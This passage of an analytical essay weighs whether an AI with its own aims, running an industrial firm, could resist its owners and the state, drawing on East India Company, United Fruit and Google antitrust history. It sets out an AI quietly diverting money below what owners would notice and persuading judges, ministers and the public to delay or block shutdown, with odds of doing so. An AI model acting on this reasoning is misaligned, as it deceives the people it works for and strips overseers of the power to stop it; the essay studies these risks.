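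Nobody can jail an AI, so it could hold out against the owner longer than a person could. But the owner can cut the power, replace the control computers and run the plant by hand, if enough people still know how. Copies of the AI elsewhere would survive, but they couldn't operate a plant that no longer accepted their commands.

An AI with its own aims would therefore do better to keep its owners happy. If it earned the drinks company $1 billion a year and quietly diverted $5 million, the owners might not notice, or might decide that investigating wasn't worth the disruption. They would almost certainly investigate if it diverted $500 million. As long as the AI depends on their goodwill, it can pursue only what they will tolerate or fail to notice.

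### When the AI persuades the state too

All three checks on the AI depend on people. A judge has to sign the order, a police officer has to enforce it and an engineer has to pull out the cable. An AI persuasive enough to build an industrial empire could presumably persuade them too. So anyone who cites courts and police as protection against such an AI assumes that the people in them would resist it, which is the point in dispute.

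The AI could lobby for laws that suit it and supply overworked officials with drafts. It could win over the public, so that a politician who closed its plants would lose the next election. Or it could concentrate on a few people, such as a minister who can drop a prosecution or the deciding member of a commission. Sometimes it might only need to create enough doubt in their minds to delay a six-year case by another two years. It could also make honest arguments about jobs and tax revenue, as Meta did in Louisiana.

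The historical cases partly support this. In 1695 Parliament discovered that the East India Company had been paying large bribes to protect its charter. In 1783 the company campaigned against a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The king had the bill defeated in the House of Lords and dismissed the ministers behind it. In 1954 the United States organized the overthrow of Guatemala's government, which had taken land from United Fruit.

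But each time, powerful people had their own reasons to do what the company wanted. George III already disliked the ministers he dismissed, and Eisenhower already feared communism. The help stopped when those interests changed. The new ministers brought in the government board less than a year after the East India Company's victory, and United Fruit was in court within days of the coup. Google's cases continued under both Republican and Democratic presidents. Brinkema gave legal and technical reasons for leaving AdX with Google, so the case is poor evidence that a company can avoid a breakup through persuasion.

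The way a state divides its power matters too. Suppose stopping the chemical works takes an inspector, a prosecutor, a judge and a police chief, and the AI has a 20% chance of winning over each. If one refusal is enough to block the attempt, the AI has a 59% chance of blocking it. But a company can face several opponents, as Google has with the federal government, a coalition of states, the European Commission and private companies. If five separate authorities could each stop the plant through four officials of their own, the AI's chance of blocking all five would be only about 7%.

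These figures assume that the authorities act independently. But a campaign that changed public opinion everywhere could influence all of them at once, and a dictator could order them all to stand down. The companies in these cases also used human persuaders, so their failures are weak evidence of how officials would cope with a much more persuasive AI.
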